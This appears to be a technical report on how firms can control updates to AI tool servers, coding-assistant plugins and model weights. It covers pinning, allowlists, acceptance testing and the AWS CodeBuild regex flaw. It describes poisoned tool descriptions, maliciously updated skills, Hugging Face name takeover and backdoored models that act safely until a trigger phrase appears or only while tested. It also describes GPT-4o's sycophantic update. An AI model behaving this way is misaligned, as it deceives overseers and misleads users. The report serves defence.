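A server's address can change as well. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the MCP registry and found that 4.2 per cent had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping their registered name. Many may only have changed hosting company. The registry doesn't hold tool definitions, so its records can't show whether the tools changed too. A client can store the approved address with the definition hashes and ask for approval again if the address changes.

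The firm also has to limit what a changed server could do. It can give the database server an account that reads only the customer table, and keep the server out of any assistant session that has access to passwords or private files.

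## Plugin marketplaces that update themselves

Even if a firm restricts its own tool servers, a plugin can add another. A single update can do this while also rewriting a skill and installing a new hook, a command that runs automatically, for example whenever the assistant edits a file. Anthropic warns that plugins can run any code with the user's privileges. Few firms have time to check every update to every plugin, so the coding assistants Claude Code and GitHub Copilot both let an administrator approve a whole marketplace and have its updates arrive automatically.

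### Approving a catalogue

Claude Code reads a marketplace's catalogue from a file called `marketplace.json`, usually kept in a Git repository. A plugin's source can be a folder in the same repository, another repository, an npm package or a zip file.

The administrator's first setting, `strictKnownMarketplaces`, lists the marketplaces that users may add. If the administrator leaves it unset, users can add any marketplace. An empty list blocks every marketplace, including Anthropic's own. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks the list when a user adds a marketplace and again at every install, refresh and update, and users can't override it. The second setting, `autoUpdate`, turns on automatic updates from a marketplace for everyone in the organisation.

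Copilot's managed settings use the same two names. GitHub released the allowlist in public preview in June 2026 and added `autoUpdate` in August. A marketplace with automatic updates must still be on the allowlist, according to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support autoUpdate for plugin marketplaces*.

GitHub's announcement described the allowlist as "removing the risk of users installing untrusted plugins", which is true only if the administrator can trust everything the marketplace's owner will ever list. Anthropic is more careful and points out that the setting matches the marketplace, not the individual plugins in it. Any plugin the marketplace lists, now or later, is therefore allowed. Users still choose which plugins to install, but with `autoUpdate` on, nobody at the firm has to choose the later versions.

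Some allowlist entries approve more than one marketplace. The entry `acme-corp/*` covers every repository under that GitHub account, including any the owner adds later. A pattern matching the firm's internal Git server covers any marketplace an employee puts there.

An administrator can also restrict an entry to one branch or tag, but Claude Code cannot pin a marketplace to a commit. The nearest substitute is to build a copy of the marketplace and its plugins into the developers' container image. Claude Code treats that copy as read-only and turns off automatic updates for it.

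### From a publisher's commit to a user's session

Suppose the firm's administrator has approved an outside company's marketplace and set `autoUpdate`. The marketplace's entry for a plugin called deploy-tools points to the plugin's own repository without specifying a commit or version number. At 9.00 on Monday, someone commits a change to that repository's main branch.

Claude Code looks for updates by comparing version strings. When neither the plugin nor the catalogue gives a version, it uses the commit's hash, so every new commit counts as a release. At 9.30 one of the firm's developers starts Claude Code, which loads the old version. After a random delay of up to ten minutes, Claude Code refreshes the catalogue, finds the new commit and copies the new plugin to disk. It then suggests running `/reload-plugins`. If the developer ignores this, the next session loads the new version.

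| Point in the update | Who could stop it | Does anyone have to approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the plugin's repository | The plugin's other developers | Only if the repository requires review |
| Listing in the catalogue | The marketplace's owner, by pinning the entry to a commit | No, because this entry follows the main branch |
| Download to the user's machine | The administrator, by turning off updates or removing the marketplace from the allowlist | No |
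| Notification | The user, by disabling the plugin | No |

The user also gets less information about an automatic update than about an installation. Before someone installs a plugin, Claude Code lists the commands, skills, hooks and servers it will add. For an automatic update, Anthropic mentions only the notification.

With a plugin from npm, it may be too late to intervene by then. Anthropic notes that Claude Code fetches these plugins with install scripts switched on, so a publisher's code can run during the download. But Claude Code installs the packages that a plugin needs from a lock file, with scripts switched off.

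The ten-minute delay starts when the session does, regardless of the release's age, so it isn't a waiting period for new releases. The first malicious agent-framework release was available for 31 minutes. A malicious plugin release available for that long would reach every user whose session checked for updates in that time.

### Official, community and third-party marketplaces

Anthropic has different arrangements for different marketplaces:

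| Marketplace | Who decides what goes in | Automatic updates |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Anthropic, at its discretion | On by default |
| Community | Anthropic, after automated validation and safety screening | Default not stated |
| Third-party | The marketplace's owner | Off by default |

Anthropic's selection of official plugins doesn't cover everything those plugins can do. Several connect to outside services such as Slack, Figma and Sentry through tool servers, and those companies can change a remote server's behaviour without any update to the plugin.

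By default, each user decides when to update plugins from third-party marketplaces, so a bad release doesn't reach everyone at once. An administrator who sets `autoUpdate` removes that protection for the whole organisation.

Anthropic's catalogue pins each plugin in the community marketplace to a specific commit, so a publisher's new commit can't reach users until someone changes the catalogue. This arrangement may have changed since Anthropic described it in July 2026, because the company's newer guide for marketplace owners tells authors who want to reach everyone to submit plugins to "Anthropic's directory".

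### Version numbers that don't fix the content

Anthropic calls a plugin "pinned" if it declares a version such as 1.0.0, but the version number controls only when existing users receive an update. If the publisher adds commits without changing the number, existing users keep their copy, while people who install the plugin later get the new code, also labelled 1.0.0. Comparing version numbers across the firm's machines wouldn't reveal the difference.

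The marketplace's owner can also set a version in the catalogue, but Anthropic warns that a version set in the plugin's own manifest silently overrides it. The plugin's author may therefore still decide when users update, even if the owner lists an old version to keep them on it.

Anthropic says the version field doesn't control updates for plugins from marketplaces hosted on claude.ai, plugins that Claude Code loads directly from a marketplace folder on the user's machine, or plugins with a "command source".

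A command source produces the plugin's files by running a command on the user's machine. This suits programs, such as code editors, that generate their own plugins. Claude Code shows the user the exact command before running it and asks again if the marketplace changes it, but the same command can produce different files each time.

Claude Code reruns the command once per session, even if automatic updates are off for the marketplace. If the result has changed, it installs the new files and can reload the plugin in the middle of the session. The command the user approved is fixed, but its output can change. In a mode meant for large plugins, Claude Code doesn't hash the files' contents, so they can change without producing a new version. The marketplace allowlist doesn't block command sources, so an administrator who wants to block them has to use a separate setting.

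Even pinning the plugin's repository to a commit doesn't pin everything that loads. By default, a catalogue entry can add skills, agents and commands to the plugin, and the entry's hooks can replace the plugin's own hooks for the same event. The marketplace's owner could therefore add a hook that runs a shell command while the pinned commit stays the same. A reviewer has to read the catalogue entry as well as the plugin's repository.

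### Renames that carry users along

A marketplace's owner can rename a plugin without breaking existing installations. If the catalogue's list of renames maps `formatter` to `code-formatter`, Claude Code updates existing users' settings to the new name and shows a one-line notice.

This could also move users to a different plugin. The checks Anthropic describes confirm that the new name leads to a plugin in the catalogue, but not that the two plugins have anything in common. If the new one comes from a remote source such as GitHub or npm, the user must install it once by hand, which gives them a chance to inspect it. A plugin stored in the marketplace's own repository doesn't need that step.

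If an administrator has required the old plugin in managed settings, Claude Code can't rewrite those settings. It still loads the renamed plugin, and it repeats the notice every session until the administrator updates the settings, which makes the change harder to miss.

A marketplace name can also come to refer to a different marketplace, because a user can have only one marketplace under each name and adding a second replaces the first. Settings identify a plugin by its own name and its marketplace's name, so the same setting could then refer to another owner's plugin. The allowlist is a good defence against this because it checks where a marketplace comes from.

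### Dependencies that nobody at the firm chose

Plugins can require other plugins. Anthropic gives the example of a platform team that publishes a bundle called `backend-standard`, which only lists the plugins its developers need. If the team adds a plugin to the list and automatic updates are on, Claude Code installs it for everyone who has the bundle. This is convenient within a firm, but an outside publisher can use the same mechanism, so approving one plugin can mean approving others that its publisher decides to require later.

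By default, Claude Code doesn't install a dependency from a different marketplace than the main plugin's, so that one marketplace can't silently bring in plugins from a source the user hasn't reviewed. But the owner of the main plugin's marketplace can make exceptions by listing other marketplaces in its catalogue, and the restriction doesn't apply to a dependency the user has already enabled. The administrator's allowlist should still block marketplaces the firm hasn't approved, because Claude Code checks it at every install.

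A dependency normally follows the latest version in its marketplace. A publisher can limit this with a range such as `~2.1.0`, which accepts 2.1.1 but not 2.2.0. For plugins in Git repositories, Claude Code then picks the highest version tag in that range. A publisher can later move a tag to different content, and Anthropic confirms that the next install will fetch the new content.

Removing a plugin can also remove a limit on another plugin's version. Suppose a deployment plugin's version range keeps a password-storage plugin at 2.1 while the marketplace offers 3.0. If the developer uninstalls the deployment plugin to reduce what is on the machine, and no other plugin sets a range, the developer will unintentionally let the next update move the password plugin to 3.0.

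### Separate switches for the program and its plugins

A firm that wants to test new versions of Claude Code before its developers get them can set `DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER`, which stops automatic updates for both the program and its plugins. Anthropic provides a second variable, `FORCE_AUTOUPDATE_PLUGINS`, for firms that want to keep plugin updates on. A firm that sets both stops automatic updates to the program but still lets publishers change the instructions and code that the program loads. That may be sensible, but it would be misleading for the firm to say it had turned off automatic updates.

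Updating Claude Code can change what an existing approval covers. Before version 2.1.193, it ignored a marketplace's list of renames and reported that it couldn't find the old plugin. Since then, it has moved the user to the new name. Since version 2.1.319, automatically updating a bundle also installs any newly added dependencies. A marketplace approval given before those releases now covers more, although the policy file is the same. Whoever maintains the plugin policy therefore needs to see Claude Code's release notes.

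### Approvals that never expire

Li and colleagues criticise skills because one approval at installation grants lasting authority. The same criticism applies to marketplaces. An entry in Claude Code's allowlist identifies a source and has no end date. An administrator might have approved a marketplace when three people maintained it and it listed five plugins. Five years later, the same entry covers whoever controls the repository and everything they've added.

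In 2026, attackers exploited users' continuing trust in installed skills on skills.sh, a public directory of skills for AI agents. They cloned skills, and the copies became malicious after people had installed them. A careful review at installation would have helped little, because the harmful content came later. High install counts would also have been misleading, since they came from when the copies were still harmless.

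A content pin would have kept existing users on the version they had installed, as long as that version didn't fetch anything new. Re-approval would have helped only if the reviewer recognised the change. A waiting period works only if it restarts with each new version. One that started at the skill's first publication would have ended before the attack began.

A familiar name is also weak evidence of trustworthiness. Claude Code blocks marketplaces that use names reserved by Anthropic, and Anthropic's validation tool rejects plugin names that look like Anthropic's own. But plugin authors run that tool themselves, and Claude Code will still install and load a plugin whose name the tool rejects.

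Skills can also declare pre-approved tools, which the assistant may use without asking. An update that adds a tool to that list removes a prompt that might have alerted the user to the update's other changes. Such an addition warrants a new decision even when the skill's other instructions are unchanged.

Claude Code has one feature that helps users withdraw old approvals. It lists marketplace plugins they installed but haven't used for at least two weeks and ten sessions, so they can remove them. But Anthropic hides the list when an organisation restricts marketplaces, so users at the firms that control plugins most closely don't see it.

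Those firms can record a review date for each marketplace in their own files. On that date, someone should check who owns the marketplace, what it has added and whether anyone still uses it. Cutting off access automatically would be risky because it would also block security fixes for plugins that developers may still have installed.

### What automated screening can do

With automated screening, software examines every submission and a person needs to look only at those it flags. This takes much less time than full human review, but it's hard to judge how much protection it gives. Anthropic's description of its community marketplace includes no error rates, and the company warns that it can't verify that plugins work as intended.

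Suppose that ten of 10,000 plugin updates are malicious, and that the screening software catches 80 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless updates. It holds eight malicious updates and about 100 harmless ones for review, and lets two malicious ones through. At ten minutes each, the 108 flagged updates take 18 hours to review, compared with nearly 1,700 hours for all 10,000.

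An attacker can improve their odds by submitting several versions of a plugin. If each of five versions has a one-in-five chance of passing the automated check, the chance that at least one passes is about 67 per cent. The figure would be lower if the versions shared a feature that the check could detect. A marketplace can make repeated attempts harder by sending a publisher's submissions to a human reviewer after one is rejected.

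Skills are hard to screen because much of their content is ordinary prose. The most effective poisoned tool descriptions in the MCPTox experiments looked like normal guidance, and a harmful sentence in a skill could too. Software can check a plugin's structure more reliably. For example, claude.ai rejects plugins with a top-level `bin` folder when an organisation distributes them through its claude.ai settings. Claude Code would otherwise let the assistant run the programs in that folder as ordinary commands.

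A firm could use structural checks to decide which updates need human review. New hooks, tool servers, dependencies and pre-approved tools are declared in files that software can compare, and an update that adds any of them would go to a reviewer. An update that only rewords a skill could still be harmful, so updates to skills that work with sensitive data shouldn't be adopted automatically just because they pass the structural check.

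Passing tests can be another condition for automatic adoption. Claude Code's `plugin eval` command, which Anthropic introduced in version 2.1.269, runs a set of tasks several times, by default both with and without the plugin, and scores the results. The tasks are stored inside the plugin, so a publisher could weaken them in the same update that breaks the plugin. A firm would do better to add its own tasks to a copy of the plugin. A plugin that passes every task could still contain malware.

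Screening works best when a content pin ensures that users get the version that passed, as in the community marketplace. Screening a plugin once and then following its main branch gives no protection against an attack like the one on skills.sh.

### Why administrators want automatic updates

If 100 developers at a firm each install ten plugins, the firm has 1,000 copies to keep current. If developers update them by hand, some will run old versions for months, including versions with known security holes. Support also becomes harder, because two people may get different results from what they think is the same plugin. GitHub presents `autoUpdate` as a way to reduce this maintenance work.

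Automatic updates can also deliver an urgent fix quickly. A developer who starts a session can have the fixed version on disk within about ten minutes. The marketplace can withdraw a plugin in the same way, by recording in its list of renames that the plugin no longer exists. Claude Code then removes it from users' settings the next time they start it. Without automatic updates, the administrator would have to contact every developer and rely on each of them to act.

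But the updates aren't always reliable. Anthropic explains that Claude Code doesn't use stored Git passwords when it refreshes a private marketplace in the background over HTTPS. It then tries to download the whole marketplace again, which can time out if the repository is large. Some developers may therefore stay on an old version even though the administrator has turned updates on, so the firm still has to check which version they are running.

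### Letting the firm write the catalogue

The firm can get most of these benefits without giving an outside company control over its plugins. It sets up its own marketplace, lists each third-party plugin at a particular commit, and allows plugins only from that marketplace. When a new release has passed screening and is a week old, a bot proposes the new commit. A person reviews proposals that add hooks, servers, dependencies or pre-approved tools, and the rest can be accepted automatically. `autoUpdate` then distributes versions that have met the firm's conditions.

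This also gives the firm control over dependencies, because Claude Code looks for them in the firm's own catalogue unless the firm allows another marketplace. When a plugin sets a version range for a dependency, Claude Code chooses a version by its Git tag. Anthropic doesn't explain what happens if the catalogue also pins that dependency to a commit. If the tag takes priority, the publisher's range could override the firm's pin, so this needs testing.

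The firm can also limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it to a few developers first. Anthropic suggests separate "stable" and "latest" marketplaces that point to different versions of the same plugins. Anthropic's admin console applies the same settings to everyone, so the firm has to assign each group of developers to a marketplace through settings on their devices or a gateway that applies a different policy to each group.

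## Model updates: moving names, dated versions and downloaded weights

A firm can review a new release of its own plugin catalogue by comparing it with the last one, line by line. To review an update to the model that uses those plugins, it has to run the model and examine what it does. A model consists of numbers, about 120 billion of them in OpenAI's downloadable OSS 120B, and further training can change nearly all of them at once. Nobody can tell by reading the old and new numbers whether the model has become worse at arithmetic or more likely to delete files.

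Version names don't reliably indicate breaking changes either. OpenAI's API reference classifies a change in how a model responds to prompts as backwards-compatible if it occurs between snapshots, which are saved versions of a model. In its example, the same prompt could work differently after a move from GPT-4o's May 2024 snapshot to the August one. This classification is understandable because OpenAI can't promise identical answers from a retrained model. But a rule that automatically accepted every "non-breaking" update would accept almost any change in behaviour.

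### Which names stay fixed

Anthropic makes the strongest promise. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, it doesn't change the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, and it releases any updated version under a new ID. In July 2026, Google said only that its stable models "usually don't change". It also offers names ending in "latest", which it moves to each new release after two weeks' notice by email.

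| Name | Kind | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| `claude-sonnet-4-6` | Anthropic model ID | Not the weights or configuration |
| `claude-sonnet-4-5` | Anthropic alias | Moves to the newest dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 |
| `gemini-3.5-flash` | Google stable name | Usually nothing |
| `gemini-flash-latest` | Google alias | Moves with every new release |
| `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | OpenAI dated snapshot | OpenAI expects behaviour to differ only between snapshots |

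Anthropic dropped dates from its model IDs starting with the 4.6 generation. The new IDs are still fixed, and Anthropic calls the belief that they move a common misconception. A policy that required a date in every model name would therefore refuse all of Anthropic's recent models, while one that accepted any name with a full version number would also accept the older dateless name `claude-sonnet-4-5`, which is a moving alias.

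A standing approval of one of Google's "latest" names can let in experimental releases, which Google describes as typically unsuitable for production use. The notice period also may not give customers time to test. Tech Dev Notes (2026), which reproduces Google's changelog, records that on 19 May 2026 Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash generally available and pointed `gemini-flash-latest` to it in the same announcement. A customer warned two weeks earlier might have had only a preview to test, or nothing at all.

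Even with a fixed ID, the provider promises only to keep the model the same, and the software around it can still change. Anthropic says updates to its request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic (the step that picks each word from the model's predictions) occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour under the same ID. A firm can detect some of these changes by running the same test cases every week, even when it hasn't changed models.

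### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also explained why the company's review had not stopped the update.

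OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them.

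Before release, the update went through several kinds of check:

| Check | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Results generally looked good |
| Safety tests | Reported no reason to block the release; mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off |

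None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers had not named sycophancy as the problem either. Some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

OpenAI then chose the favourable measurements over the testers' vague doubts and released the update. It later described the decision as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thinks the biggest mistake was giving automated tests and user trials more weight than the testers' judgement.

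That seems right about this update, but it is weaker evidence for trusting testers in general. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. If they have doubts about most updates, blocking every update they doubt would stop many good ones. Besides releasing or abandoning the update, OpenAI could have asked the uneasy testers for examples, turned those into a test, and run the old and new versions on it.

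The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night, as a quick partial fix, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update came from the genuine publisher, with no attacker involved, so it would have passed a check of its signature or provenance. A three-day waiting period would have helped a customer who could choose when to update, but ChatGPT's users couldn't. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user asked for a way to read about updates beforehand and to defer or decline them.

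OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and hadn't announced it proactively. Afterwards it promised to announce even small updates, to add tests for sycophancy, and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. These changes would give people's doubts more weight, but a company under pressure to release a model can still dismiss a doubt as too vague.

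### When a fixed version ends

A firm that wants to avoid surprises can stay on a fixed version, but only until the provider retires it. Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. After that date, requests for the model fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

| Model and service | Notice | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic API | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 |
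| GPT-5, OpenAI API | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 |
| GPT-4.1, OpenAI API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, yet it gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1. OpenAI's list of retirements doesn't include a reason for the shorter period. In October, someone complained on the OpenAI Developer Community forum that the January shutdown lacked the required notice. The stated minimum is useful for planning, but a firm that needs six months to replace a model shouldn't assume it will get that long.

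An alias can be retired along with the dated version behind it. In *Clarification needed*, another forum thread, a developer asked whether `gpt-5-mini` would keep working after OpenAI shut down its dated version. OpenAI's current list gives the same shutdown date for both. The thread also contains an earlier copy of the list, in which OpenAI recommended replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5. By mid-November, OpenAI was recommending `gpt-6.1-sol` instead. A firm that promptly followed the first recommendation would have tested a different model from a firm that waited.

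Firms that have trained their own variant of a hosted model are in a worse position, because OpenAI retires the variant along with the model it came from. From 6 January 2027, OpenAI's customers also can't start new training jobs on its self-service platform. A firm with its own variant of GPT-4.1 will lose it eight days later and won't be able to train a replacement there.

Retiring a model can also break services that other companies have built on it. The automation company Make warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that their automated tasks would fail if they still used Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 after that date. Microsoft instead scheduled automatic upgrades for standard deployments of GPT-4o on its Azure cloud from 9 March 2026, ahead of the model's retirement on 31 March, according to *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* by the tracking service Change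 Radar. An automatic upgrade keeps the service running, but on a model that the customer may never have tested. That is probably better than an outage for a tool that summarises meetings, but an outage may be safer for one that approves refunds.

Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* cites the cost and complexity of keeping old models available as reasons for retiring them, and acknowledges the loss to users who value a particular model. OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT during the release of GPT-5, then restored it. When announcing the model's final retirement, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored GPT-4o because some paying customers said they needed more time to move their work.

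### Keeping a copy of the weights

A firm that downloads a model's weights and runs them itself can keep using the model after a provider retires it. According to Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*, the data company planned to retire two of OpenAI's open-weight models, OSS 120B and OSS 20B, from its own service on 1 May 2026. Customers would lose access to Snowflake's hosted copies, but anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep using them. A firm that runs its own copy has to provide the computers and find a replacement when the model becomes outdated.

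Many firms download models from Hugging Face, a site where each model has its own Git repository. The repository's name consists of the author and the model, as in `AIOrg/Translator_v1`. A program that specifies only this name downloads the latest version. It can also specify a revision (a branch, tag or commit), but only a commit works as a content pin.

Loading a model can run code, depending on the file format. Older model files often use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding objects, and those instructions can call other programs. A malicious file could therefore steal a password as it loads. The safetensors format stores only the numbers and a description of their layout, so loading such a file can't run code. Hive Security recommends safetensors, and advises anyone who must load an older file to use PyTorch's `weights_only` setting, which restricts what the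 file can do.

Some models also need custom Python code from the repository. The Transformers library, a common tool for loading models, runs this code only if the user sets `trust_remote_code`. Safetensors doesn't protect against this code, which is in separate files. The model's settings can also point to code in another repository, which the commit pin on the weights doesn't cover. Unlike the weights, this code has a readable diff, so a person can review it and the firm can keep an approved copy.

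### Re-registered names on Hugging Face

In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described how an outsider could take over a trusted model's name without stealing any credentials. When an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the account name again, create a repository with the old model's name and upload a malicious model. Programs that downloaded the model by name would then get the malicious one.

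If the original author deleted the account and the model with it, downloads would fail until an attacker recreated the repository, which could alert users to the problem. They would get no such warning if the author had first transferred the model to another organisation, for instance after a merger. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so users' programs keep working and nobody has a reason to edit them. If the old account is later deleted and an attacker re-registers it and recreates the repository, those requests go to the attacker's repository instead.

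Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. On each service, it found models whose authors' accounts no longer existed on Hugging Face, registered one of the account names, and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to its own computers. When the team deployed the models, it gained access to the machines running them. On Vertex AI, it gained access to a container that had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The team removed its malicious code after the tests.

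Unit 42 also searched public projects on GitHub and found thousands, including some well-known ones, that referred to models whose names an outsider could claim. That figure measures exposure, and Unit 42 didn't report that criminals had used the method.

Since Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocked their deployment on Vertex AI. This should catch most abandoned names, but an attacker might register one between two scans. The next scan would then find an existing author, so Google would also need to check whether the name had changed owners. Unit 42 also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but in its report it described no comparable fix from either and warned that the risk remained. Hive Security's 2026 guide still describes deleted usernames as available for anyone to register, though it relies on Unit 42's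 research.

Pinning the model to a commit would have stopped the substitution, because the attacker couldn't put different files under the pinned commit. Unit 42 recommends pinning and, for sensitive systems, keeping a scanned copy of the model in the firm's own storage. It also advises searching code comments, examples and default settings for model names, because developers often overlook them there.

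### Writing an acceptance test

A commit pin keeps bad replacements out, but the firm still has to decide when to accept a new model. Suppose the firm has to move its coding assistant from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 5.5, the replacement Anthropic recommends. The firm can prepare an acceptance test, a fixed set of cases the new model must pass before use.

The firm starts with 300 cases from its own work. In some, the assistant has to fix a bug so that the project's tests pass. In others, it has to find a customer record or refuse to delete files outside the project. The set should also include past failures. The firm runs both models on every case and compares their answers, cost and speed. OpenAI also advises its customers to run both models on representative requests.

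Before seeing the results, the firm writes down what counts as a pass. Regulators ask makers of medical AI to do the same in their validation protocols. The firm might accept a new model that scores at most two percentage points below the old one on ordinary tasks, but it might reject any model that deletes files without permission even once.

An average can hide damage. Suppose the old model passes 276 of the 300 cases and the new one passes 264. The fall from 92 to 88 per cent could be chance if the models had answered different questions. But because both answered the same ones, the firm can look only at the cases where they disagree:

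| | New model passes | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 258 | 18 |
| Old model fails | 6 | 18 |

The new model fixed 6 cases and broke 18. If the two models were equally good, each of these 24 cases would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of the new model breaking 18 or more would be about 1 per cent. That is fairly strong evidence of a real decline. A person should read the 18 broken cases, because they may share a cause that a new instruction could fix. Even a new model with the same average score as the old one can break a task that the firm depends on.

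Models can also give different answers to the same question, so the firm has to run important cases several times and count the failures. Developers used to reduce this variation by setting a model's temperature, a control on randomness, to zero, but Anthropic's API now rejects non-default temperatures for Claude 4.7 and later models.

It should keep the test cases in its own files, because OpenAI is retiring its hosted tool for such tests on 30 November 2026, less than two weeks before it shuts down GPT-5.

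### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the new model deletes the wrong file once in every 1,000 uses. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them contain no such failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the chance of failure in each use. With p = 0.001 and n = 300, this is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 0.74. The firm would miss the problem about 74 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, it would need about 3,000 trials.

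By the same formula, if n trials produce no failures, the firm can be 95 per cent confident only that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/n, which is 1 per cent for 300 trials. If the firm's developers make 20,000 requests a day, a rate just under 1 per cent would mean nearly 200 failures a day.

These figures assume that the cases resemble real use and don't repeat one another. Thirty questions reworded ten times each provide less evidence than 300 separate questions. The firm can improve its chances of catching the failure by writing more cases for dangerous situations, such as unclear requests to clean up a folder, where the failure may be much more common than once in 1,000 uses.

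Running more trials doesn't help detect behaviour that depends on a trigger if the trigger never appears in them. Someone could train a model to write safe code unless a request contains a particular phrase, and then publish the weights. A million clean trials without that phrase would provide no evidence about what the model does when it appears. A model that could distinguish tests from real work might also behave well only in tests. Tests can also miss faults that nobody deliberately concealed. OpenAI's tests missed the main fault in the GPT-4o update because nobody had written a test for it.

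Acceptance tests are therefore good evidence of how a model handles the tasks they contain, but only weak evidence against deliberate sabotage. For downloaded models, the firm has to rely more on knowing who published the weights. For any model, it can keep backups and require a person's approval before the assistant deletes data.

### Staged rollout and rollback

After the acceptance test, the firm can give the new model a small share of real work and increase the share only if nothing goes wrong. With 20,000 requests a day and a failure once in 1,000 uses, each stage would produce the following in one day:

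| Share of requests | Requests | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 200 | 0.2 | 18 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 2,000 | 2 | 86 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 20,000 | 20 | almost 100 per cent |

A one-day trial at 1 per cent is therefore a poor test for this failure, though it would quickly reveal a model that failed half the time. Extending the trial to a week raises the chance of at least one failure to about 75 per cent, but somebody still has to notice it. OpenAI's small trial of a sycophantic model produced favourable results because people liked being agreed with. The coding firm should track restored files and reversed changes, for example, as well as its developers' ratings. It should also keep each developer on the same version throughout a stage, because some problems emerge only over many conversations.

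Returning to the old model when failures pass a set limit is a good candidate for automation, since the firm already knows how that model behaves. Moving to the next stage automatically is riskier, because it exposes more people to a model whose faults the measurements may have missed. If a tester reports a specific doubt, the automatic move should pause until someone has investigated the doubt. This gives the tester time to produce evidence without letting vague complaints block the update permanently.

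A rollback works only if the firm restores everything that changed with the model. Developers may have rewritten the assistant's instructions to suit Sonnet 5.5, and the old model may do badly with them. The firm should therefore store the model's name, instructions and settings as one version. Even with its previous version available, OpenAI needed about a day to move all its users back.

A rollback also requires the old model to still be available. If the firm had started on the day of Anthropic's notice, it could have spent three weeks on testing and three on a staged rollout, finishing on 11 November with 19 days left to roll back. A firm that switched on 29 November would have had one day. After retirement, the firm can only fall back on a different model, so it needs to test one in advance, either from another provider or from weights it has stored.

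## The AWS approver list that matched too much, and how to check a policy for widening

A firm that automates some of its updates has to write down its conditions, often as a few lines in a settings file, and those lines can contain mistakes. In August 2025 the security company Wiz reported such a mistake in four open-source projects run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Each project had a short list of people whose code AWS would build automatically, but the list also matched people AWS had not approved.

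### A list that was really a pattern

CodeBuild is an AWS service that can build and test software when someone proposes a change to a project on GitHub. Building a proposed change means running its code, and these builds had access to credentials that could change the project, so outsiders had to be prevented from starting one. According to Wiz's *CodeBreach*, published in January 2026, each project had a filter containing the GitHub account numbers of its approved maintainers. The filter was a standing approval, so CodeBuild would run whatever a listed maintainer proposed without anyone having to approve each change.

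The account numbers stood on one line with a vertical bar between them, as in `755743|812004`. This looks like a list, but CodeBuild treats it as a regular expression, a notation for text patterns in which the bar means "or". CodeBuild accepted any account number that contained the pattern. To require an exact match, the author has to add two anchors, `^` for the start of the text and `$` for the end. Without them, an entry for account 755743 also admits account 226755743. (Wiz did obtain account 226755743, which contains a listed number, but doesn't say which one. The two shorter numbers here are examples.)

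Wiz found four active AWS projects set to build proposed changes, and all four had the mistake. One was AWS's software kit for JavaScript, which Wiz says is present in 66 per cent of cloud environments and which AWS's own web console uses. Wiz demonstrated that it could take administrative control of that project's repository, then stopped and told AWS. An attacker with the same control could have added malicious code to one of the kit's weekly releases. A month earlier, someone had used a similar CodeBuild weakness to put malicious code into a release of the code editor extension for Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant. That code failed only because of a typing error.

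The missing anchors are easy to overlook, and AWS's documentation doesn't help. Wiz's researchers were looking for this kind of flaw and still thought at first that the filters were sound. *GitHub webhook events* explains that filters are regular expressions, and its examples for exact branch names have both anchors, but its examples for account numbers have neither. One of these is meant to exclude account 12345 but, as written, should also exclude account 9123456. Omitting the anchors therefore makes prohibitions too broad as well as permissions.

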